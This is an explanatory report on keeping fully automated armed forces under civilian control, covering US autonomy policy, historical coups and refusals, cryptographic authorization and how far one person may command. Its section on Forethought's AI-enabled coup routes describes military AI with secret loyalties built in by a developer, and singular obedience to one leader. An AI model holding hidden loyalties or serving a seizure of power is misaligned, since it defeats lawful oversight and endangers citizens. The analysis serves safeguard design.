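# Civilian control and chain-of-command safeguards for fully automated armed forces

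## How armed forces are kept under civilian authority, and what automation changes

Civilian control of the military is the rule that elected or otherwise lawful civilian authorities decide whether and how a state uses armed force. Officers take their instructions from unarmed civilians even though they could overpower the government. Lawful orders pass from the top of the state to the forces through a designated line of people called the chain of command.

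In the United States, voters elect a president, whom the Constitution makes commander in chief. The president gives an order to the secretary of defense, a civilian whom the Senate must confirm. The secretary passes it to a combatant commander, a senior officer who runs all American forces in one region or for one kind of operation. The order then passes through a task force, a brigade, a battalion and a battery before reaching, for example, the three soldiers in the cab of a rocket launcher, who fire. Voters also elect Congress, which is outside the chain of command but funds the military, writes its legal code and has the power to declare war.

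The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump's instruction on military and intelligence uses of AI, defines the chain of command as a "properly designated succession of individuals" who exercise authority, direction and control "to accomplish a lawful objective". Because the definition specifies "individuals" and a "lawful" objective, it excludes machines from the chain and does not cover orders with an unlawful aim.

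The political scientist Peter Feaver's *Armed Servants* (2003) uses principal-agent theory, which economists apply to employers and employees, to explain why militaries usually obey civilians. In this theory, a principal delegates work to an agent who can do it better, but the agent then knows more about the work and may want somewhat different things. When civilians delegate fighting to the military, officers come to know more than civilians about what the forces can do and what happened in the field. Feaver called it "working" when the military does what civilians would want if they could see everything, and "shirking" when it follows its own preferences. Officers may shirk by inflating the estimate of troops needed for an operation they don't want, leaking to a newspaper, or carrying out an order very slowly, but rarely by attempting a coup.

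Civilians keep the arrangement working by monitoring and punishment. They monitor through audits, inspectors general, hearings and whatever reporters dig up. Punishments run from a smaller budget to dismissal and court-martial; President Truman dismissed General Douglas MacArthur in 1951 after MacArthur publicly challenged Truman's policy in Korea. Stripped down, the logic is that the military will shirk when

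g > p × q × c

where g is what it gains by having its own way, p the chance that civilians find out, q the chance that they punish once they know, and c the cost of the punishment. If any of the three on the right falls to zero, so does the deterrent. Feaver's own model has more moving parts, since civilians also choose how closely to watch, and watching costs them something.

The theory treats disobedience as the problem to solve. Feaver held that civilians in a democracy have a right to be wrong, which seems correct for a bad budget or an unwise war. This principle fits less well when a civilian who already holds office tries to seize unlawful power, which is called a self-coup. A perfectly obedient military would help carry out the crime, and soldiers have sometimes stopped self-coups by refusing orders.

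### What a fully automated force would be

In a fully automated armed force, machines do the fighting, movement and supply, while people only give orders and maintain the system. No state has such a force, but states do have weapons and software that vary in which jobs they leave to people. *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the US Department of Defense directive on autonomy in weapons, contains the most widely used definitions of these weapons. It classifies them by who selects the target, regardless of how sophisticated the software is.

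| Kind of system | What people still do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Remotely operated platform | An operator somewhere else actively controls it | A remotely piloted strike drone |
| Semi-autonomous weapon ("human in the loop") | An operator selects the target or a specific group of targets | A homing missile |
| Operator-supervised autonomous weapon ("on the loop") | An operator watches and can stop an attack | A ship's automatic gun against incoming missiles |
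| Autonomous weapon ("out of the loop") | Someone activates it; it then selects and attacks targets | Israel's Harpy, which attacks radar emitters |
| AI that advises commanders | Commanders choose among the actions that software proposes | Targeting and planning software |
| Fully automated force | People give orders and maintain the system | None yet |

The line between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons is not always clear. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 analysis, describes the American company Anduril's Altius drones, which can carry out a whole mission alone. The company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision on each attack. The same drone is therefore autonomous or semi-autonomous depending on a setting and a standing instruction. The analysis also describes a brigade that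 launches a swarm at a particular formation of tanks, which scatter before the drones arrive. If the drones hunt them down one by one, it is unclear whether a person selected those targets, or who is responsible for a mistake.

AI that advises commanders raises a different problem, because a commander who approves everything the software proposes has handed over the decision, even though no weapon in the force has become autonomous. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that the software that combines sensor data and selects targets should be treated as a weapon system in its own right.

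A fully automated force is more than a large stock of autonomous weapons, because the work around the weapons is automated too. Today people fuel the drones, drive them to the front, draw up the plans and sign for the ammunition, and any of them can ask what the operation is for. Without these people, Feaver's account needs revising. A machine has no career, pension or liberty to lose, so punishment can work only on the people who build, maintain and command the system. Monitoring could improve, because machines can log every order and every shot, but only if someone independent can read the logs. The advantage in knowledge moves from officers to whoever understands and can alter the software. The number of people whose cooperation a president needs might fall from hundreds of thousands to a few dozen. This last point is inferred from how human armies work, since there is no automated army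 to observe.

### How far automation had gone by December 2026

Autonomous weapons have already killed people. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, describes an attack near Bakhmut, Ukraine, about two years earlier. Ukrainian operators launched ten drones into a chosen area, AI identified the targets, and at least two soldiers died. Just Security found no reports of the United States using offensive fully autonomous weapons, but it also found no direct denial from the Pentagon.

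American policy does not forbid autonomous weapons, but Directive 3000.09 requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that the "appropriate" level is not fixed and varies with the weapon, the setting and even the function within one weapon. "Judgment" means that people take part in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, though they do not have to control it by hand or approve each shot.

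The Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons does not require a human in the decision cycle to authorize an attack, but officials have repeatedly said that it does. In 2021 an army colonel who worked on defences against drones said that policy required this, an error that CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* corrects. Five years later a Defense Department official made much the same claim, as quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

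The Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons requires realistic testing, protection against tampering, and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. A weapon must finish its attack within the time and area that its commander intended, or break off or ask for further input. The under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development. The weapons go through a second review before they enter service, in which the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research. Supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against incoming weapons do not need these reviews, and the deputy secretary can waive them in cases of "urgent military need". By law, the department must notify Congress of any waiver, and of any change to the directive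 within 30 days.

The directive's gaps matter more for civilian control than the duties it imposes. Every approving official works in the executive branch under the president. The directive sets no limit on how many weapons one person's judgment may cover, so a single commander who sends ten thousand machines into a defined area for a defined time could meet the standard as worded. It also excludes unarmed platforms, cyber capabilities and anything that is not a weapon system, so it would not cover most of the supply and surveillance side of a fully automated force.

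NSPM-11, which Trump signed on 5 June 2026, ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. The stated purpose includes adopting AI systems that "respect the chain of command". 谭 (2026) reported in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, a dispatch from China's Xinhua news agency on a *Washington Post* story, that the government had published no new version by late September. No report of one had appeared by early December, so the 2023 text remains the latest public version. The memorandum also calls for military AI to be "steerable", and the White House defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behavior to pursue a given set of objectives. The definition does not specify whose objectives, although the memorandum elsewhere requires AI systems to operate in accordance with the law. Liang (2026) reported in *U.S. Senate Panel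 Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that a Senate committee approved its own draft rules on autonomous weapons in June.

On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command with "service-like authorities", according to *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). It would both buy unmanned systems and use them in operations. *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026) counts it as the military's twelfth combatant command, which would make its four-star commander a link in the chain described above. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) gives the timetable: talks with Congress about the new powers by 31 December 2026, a nominee for commander by 7 January 2027, and initial operations by 1 October 2027. The command is still a plan, and it includes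 human staff and new military careers in robotics. A new combatant command needs legislation, but the memo's two signatories wrote that if Congress passes none, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", which would be a way to build much of the command without a vote.

International rules are further off. In November 2026 the 128 states parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms, met in Geneva. Before the meeting, Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reported that the chair of the relevant committee had proposed negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons, with a draft ready by 2028. AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reports that on 21 November the states agreed only to open a path towards an agreement. Most had wanted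 a binding one, but the United States and Russia were reluctant. The states could not agree on a specific mandate to negotiate a binding ban, according to Ziegler (2026) in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. Experts now have two years to draft rules, *The Science Diplomat* reported that month, and it is undecided whether those rules will be binding.

The content is also in dispute. According to an account that 谭 relays, American and Russian diplomats in September struck out clauses on predictable and reliable operation and on human review of AI-identified targets before a strike. Even with those clauses restored, the text would concern how weapons find and hit targets. The talks have hardly touched on who inside a state may command these weapons.

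### Two tools: hashes and digital signatures

Several safeguards for an automated force depend on two ordinary cryptographic tools. The first is a hash, a short fingerprint of a file. The widely used hash function SHA-256 turns a file of any length, whether a one-line order or the whole software of a drone, into a string of 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. An inspector who holds the hash of the approved software can therefore check whether a copy taken from a machine matches the approved version, but not whether the approved version was any good.

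A digital signature ties a message to a key. The signer has a private key, which stays secret, and a public key, which anyone may have. Both are very large numbers. Software computes the hash of the order and combines it with the private key to make the signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits both the order and the key, but cannot use the public key to make a new signature. If someone alters one digit of a map coordinate in transit, the check fails. A valid signature proves only that someone used the private key on that exact message. A thief who has stolen the key can produce one, as can a former president who still has the key.

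### The tasks in order

Soldiers can refuse orders, and designers who want to replace that safeguard in an automated force first have to know what it prevented. The designers then have to decide whose orders count, including when two people both claim the presidency. The machines must be able to distinguish genuine orders from forged ones, and the state needs a record of orders that nobody can change undetected. The closest precedent for requiring more than one approval is nuclear weapons that two governments had to release together. Threshold cryptography extends this idea to larger groups by making an order valid only if at least k of n key holders approve it.

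All of this fails if one person can rewrite the software, so the report next covers control over software changes, and then how to build machines that can refuse orders. The legislature needs a real vote on deployment, and the law has to limit use of the force at home. Someone must be able to stop the force in an emergency, and legislatures, courts and inspectors must be able to examine it. The remaining questions are whether technical safeguards can replace a loyal military culture, and how much they can secure even when they work.

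## What the soldier's power to refuse has prevented, and what would replace it

American and German law both require soldiers to refuse some orders, but they differ on which ones. Under the Uniform Code of Military Justice, Congress's criminal law for the US armed forces, soldiers can be punished for disobeying an order only if it was lawful. Under the Manual for Courts-Martial, the president's rules for military trials, courts must infer that an order is lawful, so a soldier who disobeys does so at his own risk. The inference doesn't cover a "patently illegal" order, such as one to commit a crime. A soldier who commits a crime under orders can plead the orders as a defence, unless he knew they were unlawful or a person of "ordinary sense and understanding" would have known. Lawyers call orders that such a person would know to be unlawful manifestly unlawful.

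That leaves a wide middle ground of orders that are unlawful but not obviously so. A soldier who obeys one is usually safe from punishment, but a soldier who refuses risks punishment if a military judge later decides the order was lawful. Orders in a self-coup are often of this kind. An order to guard a parliament building and let nobody in, for example, doesn't sound like a crime.

Germany's Soldiers Act of 1956 gives the soldier somewhat more room to refuse. Under section 11, a soldier must not obey an order if obeying would be a crime, though if he does obey, he is guilty only if he recognised the crime or it was obvious from what he knew. He may also ignore an order that violates human dignity or serves no official purpose. The last ground matters most for civilian control, because it means an order that serves only an officeholder's private ends doesn't bind the soldier, even if obeying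 it would not be a crime.

German courts have also protected a soldier's refusal to work on software. In 2003 Major Florian Pfaff stopped work on a military software project because he could not rule out that it would support the Iraq war, which he considered illegal. A military court demoted him, but in 2005 the Federal Administrative Court cleared him on grounds of freedom of conscience. In a fully automated force, a large share of the people still able to refuse would do software work like Pfaff's.

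### The dispute over reminding troops of the duty

In November 2025 six Democratic members of Congress who had served in the military or the intelligence services told troops in a video that "you can refuse illegal orders". President Trump called them traitors. The White House complained that they had encouraged troops "to defy lawful orders", as quoted by Good Morning America. Prosecutors tried to indict the six in February 2026, but a grand jury declined.

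Senator Mark Kelly, a retired navy captain, was the only one of them whom the Pentagon could try to discipline. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can DOD Limit Retirees' Speech?* says the military code still applies to retired officers, whom the services can recall. In January, Defense Secretary Hegseth censured Kelly for conduct unbecoming an officer and harming good order and discipline, and opened a review that could cut his rank and pension. On 12 February a federal judge temporarily blocked the punishment as a violation of Kelly's right to free speech (Michigan Public, 2026). At the appeal hearing in May, two of the three judges seemed likely to side with Kelly, and the third appeared sympathetic to the government (Bloomberg Government, *Court Leans to Mark Kelly Over Pentagon in Free-Speech Fight*). One of the two, Cornelia Pillard, rejected the suggestion that Kelly had told troops to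 disobey lawful orders. Just Security's *Lessons from the Pentagon's Empty Case Against Mark Kelly* counts the same point among the most glaring problems with the Pentagon's case.

The government did not dispute that troops have a duty to refuse illegal orders. But the video mentioned no particular order, so soldiers who watched it learned that the duty exists but not when it applies. Trying to punish a senator for restating the rule probably also makes refusal look more dangerous to a lieutenant, who doesn't have a senator's position or legal team.

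### Moscow, Seoul and Beijing

On 19 August 1991 the Soviet defence minister, the head of the KGB and several other senior officials declared a state of emergency, while guards held President Gorbachev at his holiday villa in Crimea. They sent several thousand troops and more than 300 tanks into Moscow. Boris Yeltsin, the elected president of the Russian republic, held out in its parliament building. That evening a major named Sergei Evdokimov moved a few tanks over to Yeltsin's side. The plotters planned to storm the building in the early hours of 21 August, led by the KGB's Alpha unit. Officers who had inspected the site warned of a bloodbath, and Alpha's men balked. Pavel Grachev, who commanded the airborne troops, stayed in touch with both sides and didn't send his men in. Three civilians died in a clash with armoured vehicles nearby, but the assault never took place. The defence minister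 ordered the troops out later that day.

Much of this comes from the officers' own later accounts. Once the plotters had lost, every officer had a reason to remember that he had refused, so it is hard to tell whether they acted out of conscience or caution.

The South Korean record is better because the officers testified under oath within weeks or months. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law at about 10:30 p.m. on 3 December 2024 and sent special forces to the National Assembly, which has the constitutional power to end martial law by majority vote. The soldiers' helicopters needed permission to cross restricted airspace over Seoul. Colonel Kim Moon-sang of the Capital Defense Command withheld it for about 40 minutes because nobody would tell him what the flight was for. Kwak Jong-geun, the special forces commander, testified that Yoon telephoned and told him to break down the door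 and drag out the people inside, which his troops did not do. Yoon denied ordering the removal of lawmakers. Another colonel, Cho Sung-hyun, testified that he had received a similar order and had told reinforcements not to cross the bridge to the Assembly. Just after 1 a.m., 190 lawmakers voted unanimously to end martial law.

When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, it said the National Assembly had been able to vote quickly to lift martial law because citizens resisted and soldiers and police carried out their duties passively. Few soldiers openly refused orders, but they walked slowly and avoided force. A 40-minute delay at the start may have given lawmakers time to fill the chamber before it could be sealed.

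Most of the army obeyed orders in Beijing in 1989. In mid-May General Xu Qinxian, who commanded the 38th Group Army, one of the country's best formations, refused to lead it into the city to enforce martial law against the protesters. A court-martial later sentenced him to five years in prison. His refusal saved few people, if any, because the army put other officers in charge of the 38th. On the night of 3 June the 38th's troops fought their way in from the west, firing into crowds at Muxidi. The commanders of the 28th Group Army stalled when crowds blocked them the next day, and the army punished them too. Estimates of the dead run from several hundred to several thousand.

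Xu was at least as brave as anyone in Moscow or Seoul, but he had no rival authority to side with. Soldiers in Moscow could side with Yeltsin, who had been elected, and those in Seoul with lawmakers who had a vote to hold. In Beijing, the party leadership had already pushed aside its dissenters, and Deng Xiaoping, who headed the commission that commanded the army, had no rival. The leadership also brought in well over 100,000 troops from several military regions, so no single formation could stop the operation by refusing to take part.

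### How unreliable refusal is

The order in the best-known American case was about as manifestly unlawful as an order can be, which makes the case worse than Beijing in that respect. On 16 March 1968 soldiers under Lieutenant William Calley entered the Vietnamese village of My Lai expecting enemy fighters and found old men, women and children. They killed between 175 and 500 people, according to *Military AI* (Probasco and Jang, 2025). Some soldiers declined to fire, but none of them stopped the others. Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot, saw the killing from above and intervened. He landed several times, argued with Calley, and told his crew to shoot the American soldiers if they fired on him or on the villagers he was trying to get out.

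Thompson also reported what he had seen that day, and the army covered it up. The public found out only in November 1969, after Ron Ridenhour, a former soldier, wrote to members of Congress. Calley was the only person convicted by a court-martial. He was found guilty of murdering 22 people and spent about three years in custody, mostly under house arrest.

Replacing soldiers with machines would remove a safeguard, but one that often fails. When it works, open refusal is usually the smallest part of it. Kim delayed an airspace clearance, Ridenhour's letters were closer to a leak, and the Korean special forces mostly carried out their orders badly. Quiet resistance is more common than open refusal because a soldier can deny it afterwards. A soldier who isn't sure whether an order is unlawful can also still carry it out slowly.

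Feaver called much the same conduct shirking. Engineers would remove it from an automated force without anyone intending harm, because a system that clears a flight in a second instead of 40 minutes is better by every ordinary measure. People could see and debate the loss of open refusal, but the loss of reluctance would be harder to notice because nobody lists reluctance as a system requirement.

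### Forty commanders or one

Suppose that an illegal plan needs 40 unit commanders, and that each of them will comply with probability 0.95, independently of the rest. The chance that all 40 comply is

0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.13

or 13%. So even a very obedient army would probably fail the plotter. A force with one point of command needs one decision, and if the plotter holds that position, the decision is already made.

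The 13% depends on two generous assumptions. One is that the plan needs every commander. If it can succeed despite four refusals out of 40, because the plotter has spare units or can replace people as the Chinese army replaced Xu, the chance of success rises from 13% to about 95%.

The other assumption is that soldiers decide independently, when in fact they watch each other. In episode 46 of the podcast *AXRP*, the researcher Tom Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that a military coup is mainly a contest over expectations. Hardly any officer wants to fight his own army, so each tries to join the side he expects the others to join. Coup leaders therefore try to change what officers believe about one another. They seize the radio station and announce that the generals support them, which has to sound plausible. Or they call the senior officers into a room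 and declare that everyone present has agreed. Each officer sees that nobody objects and concludes that the others support the coup.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. If the plot looks likely to succeed, each commander complies with a probability of 99.5%. If it looks likely to fail, that probability drops to 54.5%. With a 90% chance of the first case and a 10% chance of the second, the average probability that a commander complies is still 95%, but the chance that all 40 comply rises from 13% to about 74%. Most of the protection in the original calculation came from assuming that the commanders decided independently.

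Correlation among soldiers can also make a plot fail. Evdokimov's few tanks had no military importance, but they and the film of Yeltsin standing on a tank were visible evidence that the army was divided. Machines running the same software would be correlated in a stronger sense, because they would all respond to a given order in the same way, with no wavering that anyone could exploit.

### Four routes to a coup with military AI

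*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes four routes someone might take to exploit this. The paper comes from Forethought, a research institute that studies the effects of advanced AI. All four routes assume AI well beyond what existed in April 2025, and all but the last assume that the state's own military has already deployed autonomous systems widely.

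The most straightforward risk is a flawed command structure in which the machines openly obey one person above the law, which the report calls singular loyalty. This can happen without anyone planning a coup. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a head of state presses for obedient robots during a crisis, citing his position as commander-in-chief, and the developers train them to follow both the law and his orders without settling which prevails. That is then settled only when an order conflicts with the law. Even machines that put the law first could be vulnerable if a leader used AI to write legal justifications they would accept.

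Machines with secret loyalties appear to serve the state but obey someone outside the chain of command. Forethought considers the head of an AI company the most likely culprit. That person could have the company's AI systems build a hidden loyalty into each new generation, until one of them designed or ran military equipment. Inspections when the military buys a system might come years too late, and might be useless if only the firm that built the system could examine it.

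An attacker could hack an automated force even if none of its systems were designed to be disloyal, disabling some of them and taking control of the rest. If AI from one developer designed most of the systems in a hurry, they may share the same weaknesses, which would make breaking into thousands of them at once more plausible.

The fourth route is to build a new force in secret. Raising a private army has always taken many people and a lot of time, which makes it hard to conceal. If AI can design the weapons and robots can make them, a company with enough factories could arm itself before the government reacted. A head of state might also abuse procurement rules to equip a personal guard. This route is the most speculative of the four because it requires an enormous hidden industrial lead, and the metals, electricity and building sites involved are hard to conceal. It is also the only one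 that safeguards inside the official armed forces wouldn't address.

### Would a partly automated force be enough?

Forethought argues that a coup would not need the whole military, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept other forces from intervening. Davidson went further in the podcast, saying it would be enough for 10% of the machines to be secretly loyal to the plotter if the other 90% defaulted to inaction in a constitutional crisis.

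The Moscow and Seoul cases mostly support this. The Moscow plotters had an army in the streets but lacked a few hundred men willing to storm one building. In Seoul, Yoon's soldiers were already inside the Assembly, but he lacked people who would drag lawmakers out. A small number of obedient machines could have done either job.

There are two reasons to doubt that a few battalions of robots would be enough to seize and run a country. First, a battalion of human soldiers in the street shows other officers that some of their colleagues have joined the coup, while a column of robots shows only that somebody has access to the controls. On Singh's account of how coups work, the robots should be much less persuasive to other generals, at least until they have beaten someone. Second, running a country is harder than taking its capital. Davidson gives the example of Ghana, where officers who had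 seized power eventually handed it back because so much of society would not cooperate. He expects that AI able to replace those uncooperative people would weaken this check, but replacing them would take far more automation than a few battalions.

The claim seems right for the first night but weaker for the following year. It also means for designers that inaction is not always a safe default when a machine receives disputed orders. If one faction controls even a small part of the force, the inaction of the rest helps that faction.

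### Machines would refuse the generals too

Human soldiers don't always refuse unlawful orders. Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, and in a typical military coup soldiers followed their officers against the government. Some didn't know they were taking part in a coup. Many of the conscripts whom Turkish plotters sent into the streets in July 2016 said their officers had told them it was an exercise. A machine that accepted orders only from the lawful civilian authority would ignore a mutinous general, even one popular with the troops, and it would not kill villagers in revenge for dead friends.

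The value of this advantage depends on the country. A state where the army has overthrown three governments might be safer with machines that obey the cabinet. In established democracies, Davidson points out, military coups are very rare, while elected leaders have dismantled the checks on their own power in Venezuela and, more recently, to a large extent in Hungary. For such a country, a force that obeys the president perfectly reduces the small risk of a military coup but increases the larger risk that the president will dismantle those checks. Law-following AI is meant to avoid this trade-off by refusing unlawful orders from both presidents and generals.

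### What a substitute has to do

Probasco and Jang imagine a "Thompson drone" flying over a future My Lai. It could show the soldiers that the people in front of them are civilians, report a commander who ignored it, or threaten to shoot. They call a machine that soldiers can ignore a coach and one that they cannot ignore an enforcer. The idea fits a massacre by a unit that has slipped out of control. It fits a self-coup badly, because there the unlawful order comes from the top, and a report to higher headquarters goes to the people who gave it. A substitute for the soldier's power to refuse has to work in that case as well, and it has four jobs:

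- Refuse. Some machine or person whose cooperation the operation needs must be able to say no, and the refusal has to survive the obvious response, which is to replace whoever refused. Xu's did not.
- Delay. The Korean lawmakers needed about two and a half hours from the declaration of martial law to the vote. An automated force could finish in less, so its designers would have to put waiting time back in for some kinds of order, without also slowing the response to a missile attack.
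- Warn. Somebody outside the chain of command has to learn of the order while there is still time to stop it. Soldiers do this by telephoning a friend or a journalist. Machines will do it only if someone has given them a recipient whom the head of state cannot remove.
- Testify. The Korean court could question the officers who had taken the calls. A machine's log may be more exact than an officer's memory, but it is useful to a court only if the people it incriminates could not edit it, and it won't record a telephone call that never passed through the system.

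## Deciding whose orders count, including when the leadership is disputed

A machine can't refuse an unauthorised order unless someone has specified who is authorised to give it. Soldiers mostly learn this informally. A private knows, without a written rule for every case, that a colonel from another regiment can order him to put out a cigarette but not to join an invasion. For an automated force, someone has to write down who can order what, in full, before the force enters service.

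### Writing down who may order what

Each entry on the list of who may give orders should name an office instead of a person, so that authority passes to the successor. It should also state the kind of order the office may give, where it applies and how long it lasts. For example, a regional commander might be allowed to send out patrols in one district for a week, while an attack on another state would require a cabinet decision. The list also needs an order of precedence for valid orders that conflict. In human armies, the order from the higher rank usually prevails, or the later order if both came from the same person. With machines, there is a good case for letting an order to stop, from anyone with authority to stand the force down, override an order to attack, even if the attack order would otherwise take precedence.

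American law gives the president a lot of room to decide whose orders count. The statute that sets out the chain of command applies "unless otherwise directed by the President", so a president can remove the secretary of defense from the chain. The White House memorandum of June 2026 calls for AI systems that respect "operational authorities" as well as the chain of command, but its public text contains no rule for conflicting orders, and it creates no right enforceable in court. It also rescinded the Biden administration's memorandum on the same subject, and the next president can rescind this one just as easily. A rule of precedence meant to bind presidents therefore has to be set by statute at least.

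Designers have three basic options, and each would handle the following order differently. The day before a vote to remove him from office, a president cites a bomb threat and orders 500 machines to surround the legislature and let nobody in.

Davidson told Filan, in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, that programming military robots to obey the head of state might be completely legal under current American law. This design is attractive in a missile attack, when there is no time to argue and only one person has to be asked. It also gives coup plotters more reason to capture that person. Matthews (2025), in *If You'll Be My Bodyguard*, studied coups from 1950 to 2017 and found that they succeeded more often when the plotters captured the leader. A captured president has little control over human troops who suspect he is speaking under duress. If machines obey him regardless, his captor might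 command the army.

If the machines are set to obey the chain of command within the law, they check first that the order came through the proper chain and then that it is lawful. Keeping legislators from a vote would be illegal in most democracies, so the machines should refuse, provided they aren't fooled by the bomb threat. The weakness of this rule is that someone has to tell the machines what the law is. Agencies in the American executive branch treat the opinions of the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel as binding, and the president nominates the head of that office. Machines that relied on such an office to interpret the law would obey the president once the office had approved the order.

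The remaining option is for the machines to obey only orders approved by several offices, such as the president, the defence minister and the speaker of the legislature. If the speaker doesn't approve an order, the machines don't carry it out. They don't have to judge the order themselves, so this works even with simple machines. It fails if one party holds all three offices, or if the president can dismiss the minister and name an acting one who will sign. Threshold authorization, the cryptographic version of this rule, doesn't help with that, because the new minister's approval is genuine. The rule may also block a lawful order if the speaker has been killed.

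No single design suits every order, so a sensible list would probably mix them:

| Kind of order | Who has to approve | If one of them is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Shoot down incoming missiles and drones | The commander on duty, under standing orders | The next officer takes over |
| Attack another state | President and defence minister, within limits the legislature has set | The successor named in statute approves |
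| Operate inside the country | President, defence minister and a legislative leader from another party | The machines stay where they are |
| Change this list | The legislature, by statute | The old list stays in force |

The machines would check whether the order is lawful in every row. It would be an early sign of trouble if a government filled a vacant ministry with acting appointees for months, or moved a type of operation from the third row to the first by calling it defence.

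### How much of the force one person can direct

Forethought proposes that no single person should direct enough military AI systems to stage a coup. This conflicts with unity of command, the military principle that one commander should direct all the forces working towards the same objective.

The principle has good reasons behind it. In October 1944, two American fleets off the Philippines answered to different superiors, Admiral Nimitz and General MacArthur. The admiral of one fleet assumed the other was guarding the San Bernardino Strait, but it had gone north after Japanese aircraft carriers. A force of Japanese battleships came through the strait at night and surprised a group of small escort carriers.

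The Pentagon plans to bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters, the Autonomous Warfare Command, Vincent reports. Each service will also set up a component command, according to Myers and Tucker (2026) in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*. Components normally take their operational orders from the combatant commander, so these would add headquarters without dividing control.

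Many rulers have divided their forces on purpose. James Quinlivan, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, called a regime's measures to prevent a military coup "coup-proofing". His paper *Coup-Proofing* (1999) examined Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria. All three built a second army beside the regular one, recruited its core from groups with family, tribal or religious ties to the ruler, and had it report to him directly, bypassing the defence ministry. The second army only had to be able to fight disloyal units close to the capital, not win a civil war. Syria had fifteen successful coups between 1949 and 1970, but Hafez al-Asad, who seized power in November 1970, was still president when Quinlivan wrote.

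Asad's system was tested in 1984, when his brother Rifaat, who had four brigades around Damascus, seemed to be preparing to replace him while he recovered from an illness. Asad brought in the Special Forces and parts of an armoured division to back up the Republican Guard. The two sides faced each other in the city for about a month, until the brothers met and Rifaat gave way. During the standoff, the sheikhs of one Alawite sect reportedly told their followers to leave Rifaat's units. Religious leaders could not draw away automated forces like this, so outsiders would have fewer ways to weaken one side in a standoff between automated commands.

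This arrangement weakened the army. Before the 1973 war with Israel, Syria gave its new T-62 tanks to the guard and to reserve divisions, and attacked with older ones. Iraq's chief of staff later said that the Republican Guard had invaded Kuwait in 1990 without his knowledge.

Three countries whose rulers survived can't show that the method works in general. The political scientist Erica De Bruin therefore compiled a dataset of the security forces of 110 countries over fifty years that included rulers who fell. In *6+1 Questions*, De Bruin (2021) explains that coups were less likely to succeed against rulers with armed counterweights outside military command. De Bruin also closely studied sixteen coup attempts, twelve of which failed. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État* reports that the threat of resistance explained the outcomes much better than any difficulty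 the plotters had in coordinating. Members of a presidential guard have a reason to fight a new regime because they expect it to disband them.

*Preventing Coups d'état* (De Bruin, 2018) finds that counterweights did not reduce the number of coup attempts, and that creating a new security force raised the odds of an attempt in the following year. The increase came from new militias and intelligence services; new presidential guards and militarised police showed no significant effect. De Bruin favours the explanation that officers resent the new forces, but can't rule out that rulers create them because they already expect a coup. If resentment is the cause, the risk of a coup would be highest during the transition to an automated army, while officers still command the troops they are about to lose.

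Counterweights also make it more likely that a coup attempt turns into civil war. *Trading coups for civil war* (Powell 2014) counted the ground forces that could plausibly stop a coup in each of 49 African states from 1970 to 2000. With other factors at their median, the chance that a civil conflict would begin in a given year was 1.1% with one such force, 1.8% with two, 3.2% with three and 5.9% with four. Powell argues that rulers give the regular army too few resources and keep the good units at home, so rebels face the bad ones. Powell (2017) later expected the effect to depend on how much the ruler has to fear a coup. A legislature that split its machines into equal commands and equipped them equally would avoid part of this problem, but it would still have several armed organisations that might fight one another.

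### A force split among five commands

Suppose that a fully automated force of 10,000 machines has five commands of 2,000 each. A plotting general has a 20% chance of winning over any one of the five commanders, independently of the others. If one commander controlled all 10,000 machines, the plot would have a 20% chance. With five, everything depends on how many commands the plotter needs:

| Commands the plotter needs | Chance of getting them |
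|---|---|
| One (the other four stand aside) | 67% |
| Two | 26% |
| Three | 6% |
| All five | 0.03% |

Splitting the force more than triples the risk if the uninvolved commands do nothing, because the plotter has five chances to find one willing commander. If they resist and the plotter needs three willing commanders, splitting cuts the risk by more than two-thirds. Each of the five people approached could also report the plot, which helps the defenders in every row. In De Bruin's case studies, too, counterweights work when they resist. Guardsmen fight back to keep their jobs, but machines will do so only if their rules require them to block any other command that moves on the capital without valid authority.

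Units on the same side of a leadership dispute also have to know about one another. Davidson told Filan that a third of an army can't beat the other two-thirds if they all know they are on the same side. This is easier to arrange with machines, because each command could automatically announce within seconds whether it had accepted or rejected a disputed order.

The 20% figure assumes that the five commanders decide independently, which they won't if one president appointed all of them or one company wrote all the software. Forethought recommends buying from several suppliers, partly for this reason. The problem is worse in a self-coup, because the president doesn't need to win anyone over if all five commands already take his orders. De Bruin's book doesn't help much here because it covers military coups but not self-coups.

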